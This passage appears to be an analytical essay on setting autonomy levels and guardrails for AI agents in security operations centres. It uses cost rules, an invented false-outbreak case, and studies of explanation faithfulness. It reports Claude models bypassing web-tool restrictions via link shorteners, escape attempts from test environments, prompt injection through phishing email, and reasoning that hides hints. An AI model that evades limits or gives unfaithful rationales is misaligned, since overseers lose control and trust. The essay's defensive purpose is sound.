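The formula has several problems. Take the isolation of a payment server, with moderate complexity (C = 0.4), high risk (R = 0.9), a well-trusted tool (T = 0.8) and both weights at 0.5. Then A = 1 − 0.65 × 0.2 = 0.87. That gives the tool almost full autonomy over an action that, if mistaken, would be among the most damaging it could take. The score also falls between level 3 (0.7 to 0.8) and level 4 (0.9 to 1.0). If trust reaches 1, A is 1 whatever the risk. Because explainability counts towards trust, a vendor could raise A by improving the explanations without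 removing any errors. With both weights at 1, maximum complexity and risk, and no trust, A is −1, which is outside the formula's own scale.

Mohsin and colleagues ran a language-model assistant in simulated attacks on a port, with four attackers against ten defenders. They report that false positives fell from 70% to 35% and average response time from eight hours to 90 minutes. These results support using an assistant, but they don't test the formula, because the team did not calculate A for any task and raised the assistant's autonomy step by step as analysts came to trust it. The formula is best read as a reminder that complexity and risk should limit autonomy.

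Yaich, Balondrade and colleagues, in *Symbiotic Human–AI Collaboration For Augmented Cybersecurity Operations*, start from the demands on the analyst instead. They list 29 functions of a SOC and rate each by how much deliberate thought it takes, how much attention it needs and how many people have to coordinate. They then describe four roles for agents:

- An Assistant recommends and summarises but never acts alone.
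- An Auto-Pilot carries out predefined actions under stable conditions.
- A Companion reasons alongside the analyst on tasks that need interpretation.
- An Operator decides and acts by itself within constraints, for example in urgent containment.

This scheme is useful for finding out where analysts need relief. Extracting data takes little thought or attention, so it is an obvious candidate for automation, while choosing a response usually takes a team and a lot of both. But executing a security command also counts as undemanding, and how easy a command is to execute doesn't indicate how much damage it could do. Cutting off a server, for example, takes one click. Yaich and colleagues also add a thirtieth function, supervising and configuring the agents. A centre that counts the hours an agent saves should subtract the hours this takes. Yaich and colleagues leave testing the whole scheme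 to future work.

The people who would be accountable for a wrong action think more about consequences. For *Navigating Autonomy*, Roch, Sievers and colleagues (2024) interviewed 27 security experts from 23 organisations, most of them in senior management. The experts first considered whether a task suited a machine, how urgent it was and how far they trusted the tool. They then weighed the benefit of using AI against the risk, which depended on how often the tool would be wrong, how far the damage would spread and whether anyone could undo it. If an attack would do serious damage and the response could be reversed, they preferred a tool that acts too quickly to one that acts too slowly, since somebody could undo the action later.

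Their examples cover five levels:

| Level | What the tool does | Examples from the experts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supports a decision | Summaries for risk management, draft policies |
| 2 | Acts after approval | Isolating machines in a major incident |
| 3 | Acts unless a person vetoes | Actions with far-reaching or hard-to-reverse consequences |
| 4 | Acts and informs | Configuring firewalls |
| 5 | Acts without informing | Monitoring, distributing user privileges |

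Some of these placements are debatable. Automatically granting privileges to the wrong account could give an intruder access to the whole network, yet this action is placed at the level for tasks with minimal impact. The experts also had trouble applying level 3. They were interviewed between November 2023 and January 2024, when most of them still regarded AI in their daily work as hypothetical, so their answers show how they reason about delegation more than how it works in practice. Roch and colleagues do not weight the factors, so two managers could apply the same list to the same server and reach opposite decisions.

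### When acting at once beats waiting

Putting costs on the experts' factors gives a simple rule. Suppose an agent has flagged an alert and could isolate the machine immediately, or wait until an analyst has looked. Three quantities matter:

- p is the chance that the alert is real.
- D is the cost of a wrong action, here of isolating a machine where nothing was wrong.
- L is the loss that the centre avoids by acting now instead of after the analyst's check.

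If the agent acts at once, it does needless harm only when the alert is false, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × D. If it waits, the centre pays for the delay only when the alert is real, so the expected cost is p × L. Acting at once is cheaper when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × D. Collecting the terms in p gives

p > D / (D + L)

In the illustrative centre, 19 of the 118 alerts the tool flags each day are real, so p is 0.16. These figures and the costs below are invented.

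| | Employee's laptop | Payment server |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a wrong isolation (D) | $200 | $100,000 |
| Loss avoided by speed (L) | $20,000 | $50,000 |
| Threshold, D / (D + L) | 0.01 | 0.67 |
| Expected cost of acting at once | $168 | $84,000 |
| Expected cost of waiting | $3,200 | $8,000 |

The agent should isolate the laptop at once, even though it will usually be wrong, but it should wait for a person before it touches the payment server. The right degree of automation differs between the two actions even though the tool and its error rate are the same, so a claim such as "the agent is accurate enough to act alone" makes little sense unless it names the action.

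L is easy to overstate because it includes only the damage that a faster response prevents, which is usually much less than the full cost of a breach. Suppose an intruder who gets from the laptop to a second machine causes $200,000 of damage, and one intruder in ten manages this within the ten minutes an analyst needs for a first verdict. L is then $20,000. In a centre where alerts wait for an hour, many more intruders would reach a second machine before an analyst responded, and L would be several times higher. Fast analysts therefore weaken the case for automatic containment, and speeding up analysts might cost a centre less than fixing its agent's mistakes.

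The rule also assumes that analysts, given time, refuse every wrong isolation. If they refuse only half, waiting prevents only half of the needless harm, so the formula should use half of D. For the payment server, this lowers the threshold from 0.67 to 0.5. If analysts approve everything, the threshold drops to zero, because waiting delays the response without preventing any needless harm. A centre in that position should fix its approval step before giving the agent more power.

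### Where the rule goes wrong

D and L are only estimates, but the answer is often the same even when they are far off. At p = 0.16, acting at once is cheaper as long as D is less than about 0.19 times L. For the laptop, waiting would be cheaper only if a wrong isolation cost more than about $3,800, which is 19 times the guess. For the server, acting at once would be cheaper only if speed saved more than about $525,000, over ten times the guess. For other actions, a small error can change the answer. If wrongly locking a sales manager's account costs $3,000 and speed saves $20,000, the threshold is 0.13 and the agent may act, but if the wrong lock costs $4,000, the threshold rises to 0.17 and the agent may not. When a plausible change in a guess reverses the answer, the centre should leave the decision with a person until it has better figures.

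A rule for single alerts also misses how costs add up. Suppose all 2,000 of the centre's daily alerts concerned laptops, and the agent isolated every laptop without triage. The 1,980 wrong isolations would cost $396,000 and the 20 right ones would save $400,000, so isolating them all would narrowly pass the rule, though no company would tolerate it. Even if the agent isolated only the 118 flagged machines, 99 people a day would lose their laptops unnecessarily. The help desk would fall behind, employees would look for ways around the tool, and the ninety-ninth wrong isolation would cost far more than $200. D is a fair estimate only while wrong actions are rare enough for the organisation to absorb, so the agent needs a cap on how many machines it can isolate in an hour. The tool's technical limits have to enforce this cap, so that it doesn't depend on the agent's own reasoning.

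The chance that an alert is real varies by alert type, and an average can hide large differences between types. Suppose the 118 flagged alerts consist of 20 about rapid file encryption, of which 15 are real, and 98 about unusual logins, of which 4 are real. The average is still 0.16, but p is 0.75 for the encryption alerts and 0.04 for the login alerts. With these separate values, the laptop passes for both types, while the payment server passes only for encryption alerts.

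But a centre shouldn't act on that 0.75 after one day. If 15 of 20 alerts are real, the true share could plausibly be between about 53% and 89%, a range that includes the server's threshold of 67%. Finding out whether the true share is above the threshold would take weeks of alerts checked by analysts, and serious alerts on payment servers are rare. A person should probably still decide on actions affecting the server, even where the calculation seems to favour the agent.

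Attackers are harder to deal with because they can change p on purpose. Someone who learns that the agent isolates servers at the first sign of encryption can imitate that sign and make the agent shut the business down. If an attacker adds 20 fake encryption alerts to the centre's usual 20, only 15 of 40 involve real encryption, and p falls from 0.75 to 0.38, but the agent would still act as though p were 0.75. The attacker can also strike on the busiest shopping day of the year, when a payment server is worth far more than on the average day used to estimate D. Simple versions of this trick need no knowledge of AI. If a tool locks accounts after repeated failed logins, anyone who can guess usernames can lock people out, including the analysts.

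Before automating an action, a centre should work out what an outsider could gain by triggering it. An attacker who gets one laptop isolated gains little, but one who gets a payment server isolated may have achieved the whole purpose of the attack without breaking into the server.

### Closing an alert is an action too

When an agent closes an alert, nothing changes on the network, but closing it can still do harm because nobody will look at the alert. The possible error is a false negative, so the cost rule needs another form. Closing an alert without a check costs less than checking it when the probability that the alert is real, multiplied by the cost of missing it, is less than the cost of the check.

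In the illustrative centre, the tool closes 1,882 alerts a day, one of which is real. If an analyst's time costs $60 an hour, a ten-minute check costs $10, and checking every closed alert would cost $18,820 to find one attack. This would be worthwhile if missing a real alert cost more than that on average. A serious intrusion could easily cost more, but the average cost of a missed alert is lower than the cost of an intrusion because another alert often exposes the same intruder.

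The centre doesn't have enough analyst time to reach that certainty anyway. Checking every closed alert would take about 314 hours a day, and its analysts have 52 to spare, enough to check roughly one in six. They can use some of those hours to check a small random sample of every alert type, which shows where the agent's closures are unsafe, and spend the rest on types where a miss would do serious damage. The agent might then close alerts about routine port scans by itself while analysts continue to read every alert about an administrator's account.

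How reversible an action is depends on whether anyone will notice a mistake as well as on whether the software can undo it. An employee whose account the agent wrongly locks will ring the help desk within minutes, so the centre learns of the mistake before it does much harm. When the agent wrongly closes an alert about an intruder, an analyst can reopen it with one click but may have no reason to, because nobody has reported a problem.

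### Six actions compared

Taking a quick, reversible action first can make a permanent one less urgent and give people time to decide on it. Once the agent has isolated a laptop, an intruder can no longer use it to reach other machines, so wiping it ten minutes earlier gains little. If waiting to wipe a compromised laptop costs $100 and wiping a clean one costs $3,000 in lost files and working time, wiping immediately is worthwhile only when the probability of compromise is above about 0.97. Wiping also destroys evidence that the investigator may need.

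An action's reach deserves separate attention because an action that looks small in the tool can still affect everybody. Mohsin and colleagues include blocking a known malicious address among the tasks suited to the highest autonomy (0.8 to 1.0). That is reasonable if the address serves only an attacker, but many websites can share one address, and a company-wide block might also cut off a supplier.

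The levels in the table are judgements based on the cost rule and the weaknesses described above, and no study has tested them as a set. They assume a typical office network. In a hospital, a laptop that looks ordinary may be running equipment that a patient depends on, in which case it belongs in the same row as the payment server.

| Action | Reversibility | Reach | Urgency | Suggested level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
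| Closing an alert | One click, but the mistake may stay hidden | One alert, possibly a whole intrusion | Low | Human out of the loop for alert types with a low measured miss rate, plus random audits; otherwise human in the loop |
| Isolating an employee's laptop | Minutes | One person | High | Human on the loop, with a cap on isolations per hour |
| Locking an ordinary user's account | Minutes | One person, in every service they use | High | Human on the loop; human in the loop for administrators and accounts that run services |
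| Blocking an outside address for the whole company | Minutes, once somebody notices | Everyone who uses a service at that address | Medium | Human on the loop for addresses that serve only attackers; otherwise human in the loop |
| Isolating the payment server | The connection returns in minutes, the lost sales may not | All customers | High | Human in the loop, with somebody always available to decide |
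| Wiping and reinstalling a machine | Permanent for evidence and files without a backup | One machine and its users | Low once the machine is isolated | Human in the loop |

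## Building limits into the tool before it is switched on

Choosing a level of automation for each action achieves little unless something stops the agent from exceeding it. A guardrail is a limit on what the agent can do that holds regardless of what the agent concludes. For example, if the agent's credentials give it no power over the payment server, it can't isolate that server even by mistake. An instruction such as "never isolate the payment server" is not a guardrail, because it works only if the agent interprets and applies it correctly every time.

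Agents sometimes get around limits. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes how Claude models used link-shortening services to evade a restriction in a web tool. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that in most of the cases Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. A limit therefore has to cover every route to the outcome it is meant to prevent. Blocking the isolation command for the payment server is not enough if the agent can also cut the server off by editing the firewall.

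National cyber agencies want such limits in place before an agent starts work. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, calls for constraints that agents cannot override. It refers readers to the zero trust guidance of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Under zero trust, a system checks every request, wherever it comes from. For an agent, this means that a central service checks its identity and permissions at each action, not just when it starts up.

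The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, this advice rules out automatically isolating even a laptop. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) was less restrictive in a July statement. It expects agents to help defenders considerably, but wants humans to approve high-impact actions and to be able to interrupt an agent and, where necessary, reverse what it did.

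### A false outbreak on 300 machines

An invented case shows what each limit does. The company that the illustrative centre protects installs a new backup program on 299 employee laptops and the payment server. The program encrypts files before copying them, which sets off alerts about rapid file encryption on the first 40 machines to run it (39 laptops and the payment server). The agent searches the endpoint logs, finds the same unfamiliar program on the other 260 laptops, concludes that ransomware has infected all 300 machines and sets out to isolate them.

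Much of this reasoning is sound. The program is on all 300 machines, and three-quarters of this centre's encryption alerts are real. The only missing fact is that the IT department installed the program. At the earlier invented costs of $200 per laptop and $100,000 for the payment server, the mistake costs 299 × $200 + $100,000 = $159,800. The true figure would be higher, because a help desk could not handle 299 calls in one morning.

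### Limits on what the agent can reach

An agent should start with read-only access, like the university's agent. In the false outbreak, an analyst would get an alarming report and nobody would lose a connection. But in a real outbreak, every infected machine would stay connected until a person acted. Read-only access also doesn't stop data from leaving. An agent that can send a suspicious file to an outside scanning service can send a confidential contract the same way, so outside lookups need their own limits.

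Once the centre lets the agent act, it should give the agent a fixed set of functions instead of a command line that accepts any command. An isolation function might accept one machine and one alert number, and ordinary code would then check that the alert is open, recent and about that machine. The agent could isolate the 40 machines with their own alerts but not the other 260, and it would have no way to enter "all laptops". The drawbacks are that somebody has to build and maintain each function, and that in a real outbreak the check would leave connected any infected machines that had not yet triggered an alert.

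The agent also needs its own credentials. If it works through an analyst's administrator account, it can do everything that account allows, and the logs can't show whether the agent or the analyst isolated a machine. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends a distinct identity for each agent and credentials that expire when the job is done. The centre could issue one credential for reading logs and another, valid for a few minutes, that can isolate laptops but not the payment server. The centre would then have more accounts to manage, and if the service that issues credentials fails, the agent can't contain anything.

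Another limit is a list of protected machines and accounts, which the agent must leave to a person. It should cover servers that customers depend on, administrators' accounts, accounts that run services, and the security centre's own systems. Such lists go out of date, and an agent may isolate a payment server that somebody installed last week and forgot to add. A list of the machines that the agent may touch is safer when it is out of date, because the agent leaves a forgotten server alone. With either list, an intruder on a machine that the agent may not touch has more time, because a person has to decide what to do.

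### Limits on how many actions and for how long

The centre gets about 20 encryption alerts a day, or 0.83 an hour. If they arrived independently and at a constant average rate, more than five would arrive in the same hour only about once every six months. A cap of five isolations an hour would therefore seldom interfere with routine work. In the false outbreak, it would stop the agent after it had isolated five laptops, at a cost of $1,000. If one of the five machines were the payment server, the cost would be $100,800, so the cap can't replace the protected list.

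Once the agent has isolated five machines in an hour, it should be unable to isolate more until a person has reviewed the situation. If the count reset every hour without a review, the agent could isolate 40 machines in an eight-hour shift. The cap must also apply to all copies of the agent combined, because ten copies with separate caps could isolate 50 machines an hour.

A cap does the most harm when the agent has correctly detected an attack. If real ransomware had reached 300 machines, the agent would isolate five and leave 295 connected until an analyst lifted the cap. The centre can shorten that delay by paging an analyst as soon as the agent reaches the cap and letting the analyst lift it with one command.

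Automatic expiry, where an isolation ends after an hour unless somebody extends it, corrects mistakes that nobody notices. It is risky for alerts that are usually right, such as the encryption alerts, because if nobody reviews the isolation in time, an infected laptop will usually go back on the network. Expiry makes more sense for account locks that follow unusual logins, because only 4% of those alerts are real.

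The centre has to be able to reverse a mistake that affects many machines at once. If reconnecting one laptop by hand takes five minutes, reconnecting 300 takes 25 hours of work. The centre should save each machine's settings before the agent changes them, write a script that restores a whole batch, and regularly run it on test machines. It also has to find out in advance which actions cannot be undone. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes for its user, removed another customer from a waiting list in the process, and could not undo the removal.

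The tool that reverses an action can break down. *Microsoft Outage Hit More Than Outlook* (Jain) reports that during an outage in November 2026, administrators could have trouble releasing emails that Microsoft's security software had quarantined. According to *Microsoft 365 Outage Cause* (Ticong, 2026), Microsoft traced the outage to a months-old Windows defect and to failures in recovery. A centre that isolates machines from one console should have a way to reconnect them without that console.

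### Trial runs and staged release

In a trial run, the agent makes decisions on live alerts, but the software records them instead of carrying them out. A trial run during the false outbreak would produce a list of 300 proposed isolations, and the centre would learn that its agent can mistake a backup for ransomware without isolating anything. Technical controls have to stop the agent from acting on live systems, because its instructions may describe its environment incorrectly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes incidents in which Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, while a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. The drawback of a trial run is that the agent contains no real attacks during it.

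Staged release means giving a change to a few machines first and widening it only if nothing goes wrong. The best-known example of why this matters is the outage CrowdStrike caused on 19 July 2024, which involved no AI agent. CrowdStrike sent new detection rules to its customers' Windows machines. The company's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes these rules as a way to collect data on possible new attack techniques.

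CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a mismatch that dated from February. The definition for this type of rule listed 21 input fields, but the program on each machine supplied only 20 values. The tests and earlier rules accepted anything in the 21st field, so the program never had to read it until one of the new rules required it to. An automatic validator was also designed for 21 values, so it approved that rule. When the program tried to read the missing value, Windows crashed because the program ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system.

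CrowdStrike withdrew the rules after 78 minutes. By then they had crashed more than eight million devices, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Withdrawing the rules didn't repair those machines, and about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows installations were back online only by 29 July. Microsoft observed that organisations with recent restore points recovered faster. If CrowdStrike had first sent the rules to 1% of the affected machines, about 80,000 would have crashed, and the company would almost certainly have noticed.

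CrowdStrike now tries new rules on a small group of machines, then on successively larger groups, and measures the effects before each step. Customers can also choose when and where to install the rules. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) requires the security vendors in its partner programme to release updates gradually and monitor them. Microsoft has also built a way for security products to run outside the kernel, where a fault is less likely to crash the whole machine. However, CRN's *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates* describes this as optional for vendors.

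CrowdStrike treated the rules as configuration data, not code, and did not test each new one in the program that would run it. A security centre could make the same mistake with an edited instruction, a new tool description or an updated language model, any of which can change which machines the agent isolates. Each change needs its own trial run and staged release. These steps delay protection, most of all for the machines that receive a new rule last.

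Staging a centre's own changes doesn't help when a vendor's verdict is wrong for many customers at once. In September 2026, Microsoft Defender mistakenly marked ordinary Google links as malware and blocked them, as WinFuture's *Safe Link spinnt* (2026) reports. SC Media's *Microsoft Defender bug causing crashes resolved* mentions an earlier false positive in May, when Defender flagged the company DigiCert's root certificates, which computers use to check that websites and programs are genuine. Both cases involved wrong blocking or labelling rather than isolation, but an agent that accepted Defender's verdict as evidence could have received the same false alarm from hundreds of machines at once, as in the invented outbreak.

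### Action logs and a stop control

A full action log records what the agent did, the evidence it had, the function and inputs it used, and which version of the model was running. The log doesn't prevent the agent from wrongly isolating machines, but it gives the analyst a complete list of machines to reconnect. The analyst can also use it to see that all 300 verdicts were based on the same program.

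The agent must not be able to alter this log. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that installs software updates and has broad write access. An insider asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both because its permissions allow it. The agencies recommend running agents where they cannot write to logs, and holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it. Full logs are large and much of their content is repetitive, so they also need good search tools.

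A stop control should withdraw the agent's credentials in a system that the agent cannot change, because an instruction to stop works only if the agent follows it. It should also cancel commands queued in the endpoint tool, which might otherwise keep isolating machines after the agent has stopped. Part of this can be automated. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier for the company's own tests that detects attempts to escape the test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

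Analysts may hesitate to use the stop control if it also halts triage, because they can't keep up with the alerts without the tool. With separate controls for containment and triage, an analyst can end the isolations while the tool keeps sorting alerts.

The table shows what each limit would do in the false outbreak if it were the only one in place. At the assumed rate of one machine isolated every two seconds, an analyst who stops the agent after five minutes prevents half of the isolations.

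| Only limit in place | Machines isolated | Cost at the invented prices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | $159,800 |
| Read-only access or a trial run | 0 | $0 |
| Function that requires an alert on the same machine | 40 | $107,800 |
| Credentials or a protected list that exclude the payment server | 299 | $59,800 |
| Cap of five, then suspension | 5 | $1,000, or $100,800 if the payment server is among them |
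| Staged release that has reached 30 laptops | At most 30 | At most $6,000 |
| Stop control after five minutes | 150 | $30,000, or $129,800 if the payment server is among them |
| Automatic expiry after an hour | 300, for an hour each | Up to $159,800 |
| Tested reversal or an action log | 300 | Up to $159,800, with a faster repair |

A centre that lets its agent isolate laptops can still combine most of these limits. The function blocks isolation of the 260 laptops without alerts, the protected list prevents the agent from isolating the payment server, and the cap suspends the agent after it isolates five laptops. An analyst then finds the backup program in the IT department's change records and reconnects the five laptops.

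### Why the limits have to come first

Suppose the centre gives its agent an administrator account because that is the quickest way to get it working. Within a year, analysts have built routines around the agent and other scripts call it. By then nobody knows which permissions it needs, and removing one may break something. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a similar history for a hypothetical purchasing agent. Its owners grant it broad access for convenience and check its permissions only at launch, and other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker who takes over a minor tool connected to it can then change contracts and approve payments.

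Logging and reversal work only for actions the agent takes after they are set up. A log that starts in June won't show why the agent closed an alert in March, and a script can't restore settings that nobody saved.

It also becomes harder to switch the agent off for repairs. The twelve analysts never had time to check all the alerts it closes, but once managers are used to having every alert examined, they may prefer a faulty agent to a week without one.

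### Attackers can write what the agent reads

An agent that investigates alerts reads text that attackers may have written, such as a phishing email or a username typed into a login page. A language model receives this text together with its instructions and may follow commands hidden in the text, an attack known as prompt injection. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a phishing email that gets an agent monitoring a mailbox to download malware. The agencies recommend filtering what the agent reads, but describe this as only a partial remedy.

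Guardrails work even when the agent is deceived. If an attacker manipulates it into isolating machines, the cap and the protected list still limit how many and which ones it can isolate. The limits are weaker against an attacker who wants the agent to do nothing. If a log entry falsely describes a theft as a scheduled backup, the agent may close the alert, which it is normally allowed to do. The centre can bar the agent from closing alerts about protected machines and audit a random sample of the others. It should also require evidence from records that outsiders can't write. For example, the IT department's own backup schedule is better evidence than a program's description of itself.

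### Whether a second model is an independent check

The Australian Signals Directorate also suggests having a second agent check new tasks against policy before the first agent carries them out. It recommends that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes.

A second model helps less the more it repeats the first one's mistakes. The illustrative centre's tool wrongly closes one of the 20 real alerts each day, or 5%. If a second model also missed 5%, and its errors were independent, both would miss the same real alert once in 20 days. If the second model repeated half of the first one's mistakes, both would miss a real alert every two days, and if it repeated all of them, the centre would gain nothing. If the second model also flagged 5% of the harmless alerts the first had closed, analysts would have about 94 more alerts to examine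 each day, which would take nearly 16 hours.

An experiment with program code gives reason to doubt that the errors are independent. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked eleven model configurations from four vendors to judge whether pieces of code had a security flaw. They also gave the models notes from an analysis tool, but falsified some of them to indicate either that a missing safety check was present (a false assurance) or that an existing check was missing (a false alarm).

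False assurances misled the models much more easily than false alarms did. One DeepSeek model found 75% of the flaws when the notes were true and 64% when they contained false assurances about the same operations. Four of the seven models that Liu and Gao added for a replication lost 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy for any model and sometimes raised it, apparently because the model looked for the missing check and found it. The DeepSeek model disputed false alarms in 80% of its answers but false assurances in only 28%. When Liu and Gao had it verify each claim separately, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances, so it could catch most false assurances but often did not check them.

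If the same holds for security alerts, a second model should be better at reviewing proposals to isolate a machine than proposals to close an alert. It would tend to check an alarm such as "This laptop has ransomware" but might accept an assurance such as "This is a harmless backup." This is a guess based on a different task, and the size of the effect varied between models. One of the seven models in the replication flagged almost everything as flawed, regardless of the claims in the notes.

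Presenting the assurances to the DeepSeek model as claims to verify did not reliably help. Its detection rate rose from 64% to 82% on the first set of code, but only from 38% to 45% on new code, which could be chance. Verifying the claims in a separate step worked better. One call to the model compared each claim with the code, and a second call judged the code with the refuted claims marked. In a test on unseen code, this raised detection under false assurances from 54% to 66%. A second model improved only from 78% to 84%, which could also be chance. The method doubles the number of calls.

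In the false outbreak, even a careful second model could miss the mistake if it had only the same endpoint logs, because they show an unfamiliar program encrypting files but not who installed it. A short script that looks the program up in the IT department's change records would catch the mistake, because those records contain evidence the agent didn't have. If the centre also wants a second model, it should give that model the change records and the original logs, but not the first agent's report.

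## Designing explanations that analysts can check

An analyst who receives an agent's verdict can accept it, redo the investigation or check the agent's explanation. In the illustrative centre, redoing the investigation takes the ten minutes that the agent was supposed to save. Checking is a real alternative only if the explanation has high verifiability, which means that an analyst can confirm the tool's claims with little effort and without redoing the investigation. Many explanations from security tools lack high verifiability.

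### Four things called an explanation

*Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025) compares explanation methods on one line from a Linux server's log. The line records a "Failed password for invalid user 'admin'" from the address 192.168.3.45. A security product could present any of four things as an explanation for an alert about this line. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Explanation | What the analyst sees | What she can learn from it |
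|---|---|---|
| Feature scores | "invalid user" +0.50, "admin" +0.30 | Which parts of the line raised the detector's score |
| Written rationale | "Someone is guessing administrator passwords" | An interpretation that fits the verdict |
| Confidence figure | 85% | How often such alerts are real, if somebody has checked the figure against past alerts |
| Evidence | The log line and every other login attempt from that address today | What happened on the network |

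Feature scores usually come from LIME and SHAP. LIME makes many small changes to the input, records how each one affects the detector's score, and fits a simple model to the results. Rastogi and colleagues show LIME highlighting "Failed password", "invalid user" and "admin" in the failed login. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings according to what each member contributed.

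Suppose, as in the table, that the detector's score is 0.05 with neither phrase, 0.45 with only "invalid user", 0.25 with only "admin", and 0.85 with both. "Invalid user" raises the score by 0.40 when added first and by 0.60 when added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.50. The same calculation gives "admin" 0.30. The two values add up to the full rise of 0.80, from 0.05 to 0.85.

The analyst now knows that the detector reacted to a nonexistent user called "admin", which she could have guessed from the log line, but she still doesn't know whether this is an attack. Addresses that begin with 192.168 belong to internal networks, so the attempt came from another machine inside the organisation. That machine might belong to an intruder looking for a way into the server, or it might run a forgotten script with an old username. To find out, she needs to know who owns the machine and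 what else it has tried to log in to. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026) notes that LIME and SHAP describe associations within a fitted model and don't by themselves establish causes.

The scores can also misrepresent the detector. In *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (2025), Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues trained a neural network on alerts from a university SOC in Estonia and tested four scoring methods on 2,000 of them. They replaced groups of features with neutral values and measured how well the changes in the network's output correlated with the scores, where 1 is a perfect match. LIME reached 0.42 and SHAP 0.40, while DeepLIFT, which works only on neural networks, reached 0.76. *Extending XReason* (2025) compared LIME and SHAP with a method that logically proves which features were responsible for a prediction.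 The average rank correlations with that method were only 0.18 for LIME and 0.14 for SHAP.

Feature scores are also awkward for agents, because an agent that chooses its own searches has no fixed list of inputs to score. Giving an agent the scores as extra evidence can also make it less accurate. Zhang (2026), in *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools*, had small language models classify network traffic from the outputs of four detectors, some of which Zhang had corrupted. In one test with two corrupted detectors, a model's accuracy rose from 77% to 96% when Zhang removed the SHAP feature scores. Zhang's explanation is that every attack looks unusual compared with normal traffic, so the scores rarely help tell one attack from another.

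### Why a fluent rationale can mislead

A rationale is easier to read than a list of scores, and it seems to show how the model reached its answer. An explanation is called faithful if it actually does show this. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets out four requirements for faithfulness. Each step has to matter to the answer, the answer has to depend on the steps, the text has to include every decisive factor, and the reasoning has to be valid.

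A model's explanation of its answer may not describe how it reached that answer. Researchers who traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59 found that it relied partly on a kind of lookup table for adding something near 36 to something near 60. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one, the method taught in school. According to *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), this can happen because a model produces its self-explanation in a separate computation that starts from the finished answer, and nothing guarantees that this computation uses the information that led to the answer.

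Researchers usually test faithfulness by planting a hint in the question. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 openly available reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with various hints that pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 70% of these cases on average, ranging from 40% to 90% across models. Classifying the same texts differently gave an average of 83%, so the exact level is uncertain.

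Two of the hints resemble things an agent might find in a ticket system. The model mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 36% of the time when it was told that it had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation, and 54% of the time when it was told that a Stanford professor favoured the answer. In the same way, an agent might close an alert because it closed a similar one last week, or because a senior analyst left a note, and then give analysts a different reason.

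Using a rough keyword count, Young also found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' working texts but only 28.6% of their final answers. Analysts normally read the answer, so a centre should keep the working text in the action log where the vendor provides it, even though few people will read it during triage.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a rationale that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because any short text leaves things out. They took rationales that had failed the hint test and replaced each with three dots. In many settings this changed the model's answer in over 20% of cases, so those rationales had affected the answers. They also had the models write many rationales for the same question. One model mentioned the professor hint at least once in 16 attempts about 90% of the time. For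 hints in metadata or visual marks, extra attempts made little difference.

The objection weakens the claim that rationales are merely decorative, but it doesn't help the analyst much. If last week's verdict decided the case and the rationale doesn't mention it, she can't check that verdict, whatever we call the omission.

A rationale can also misstate the evidence, which is easier to catch. In one version of Zhang's experiment, the agent also received a number from a check that compared the traffic with known examples. In 307 cases, the agent adopted the corrupted detectors' wrong label although the check favoured the right one. In 88% of those cases, its rationale cited the check as support for the wrong label. A fixed rule that used the same number never adopted a corrupted label. Zhang ran this test on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and current large models may misread such a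 number less often. But an analyst can catch the mistake in seconds if the number appears next to the rationale, and can't catch it from the rationale alone.

When an analyst is deciding about one alert, it matters more that the explanation's claims about the network are true than that they were the model's real reasons. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) compared models' explanations with descriptions of the actual attacks and gave the explanations average scores between 3.79 and 4.64 out of 5, depending on the task. These scores are encouraging, but they cover only attacks that the models had correctly identified. Faithfulness to the model's real reasons becomes important when the centre decides how far to trust the agent with future alerts, because an explanation that omits those reasons does not help analysts predict where they will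 fail.

A centre can test whether cited evidence affected a model's decision without looking inside the model. *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems* (2026) describes such a test. Software first confirmed that the model had copied every piece of cited evidence exactly from the input. Removing the cited evidence then changed 73% of the decisions, while keeping only that evidence preserved 96% of them. If an agent's verdict stays the same when everything it cited is removed, either other records also support the verdict or the citations had little effect on it. An analyst should find out which before relying on that agent's citations.

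### What a confidence figure means

A confidence figure is calibrated if it matches how often the tool is right. Among alerts that a calibrated tool marks as 80% likely to be attacks, about 80% are attacks. In the illustrative centre, 15 of 20 encryption alerts are real. If the tool shows 95% confidence for all 20, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. To find such errors, the centre groups past alerts by the tool's stated confidence and compares each group with what analysts later found. Software can then correct the displayed figure to 75% for such alerts.

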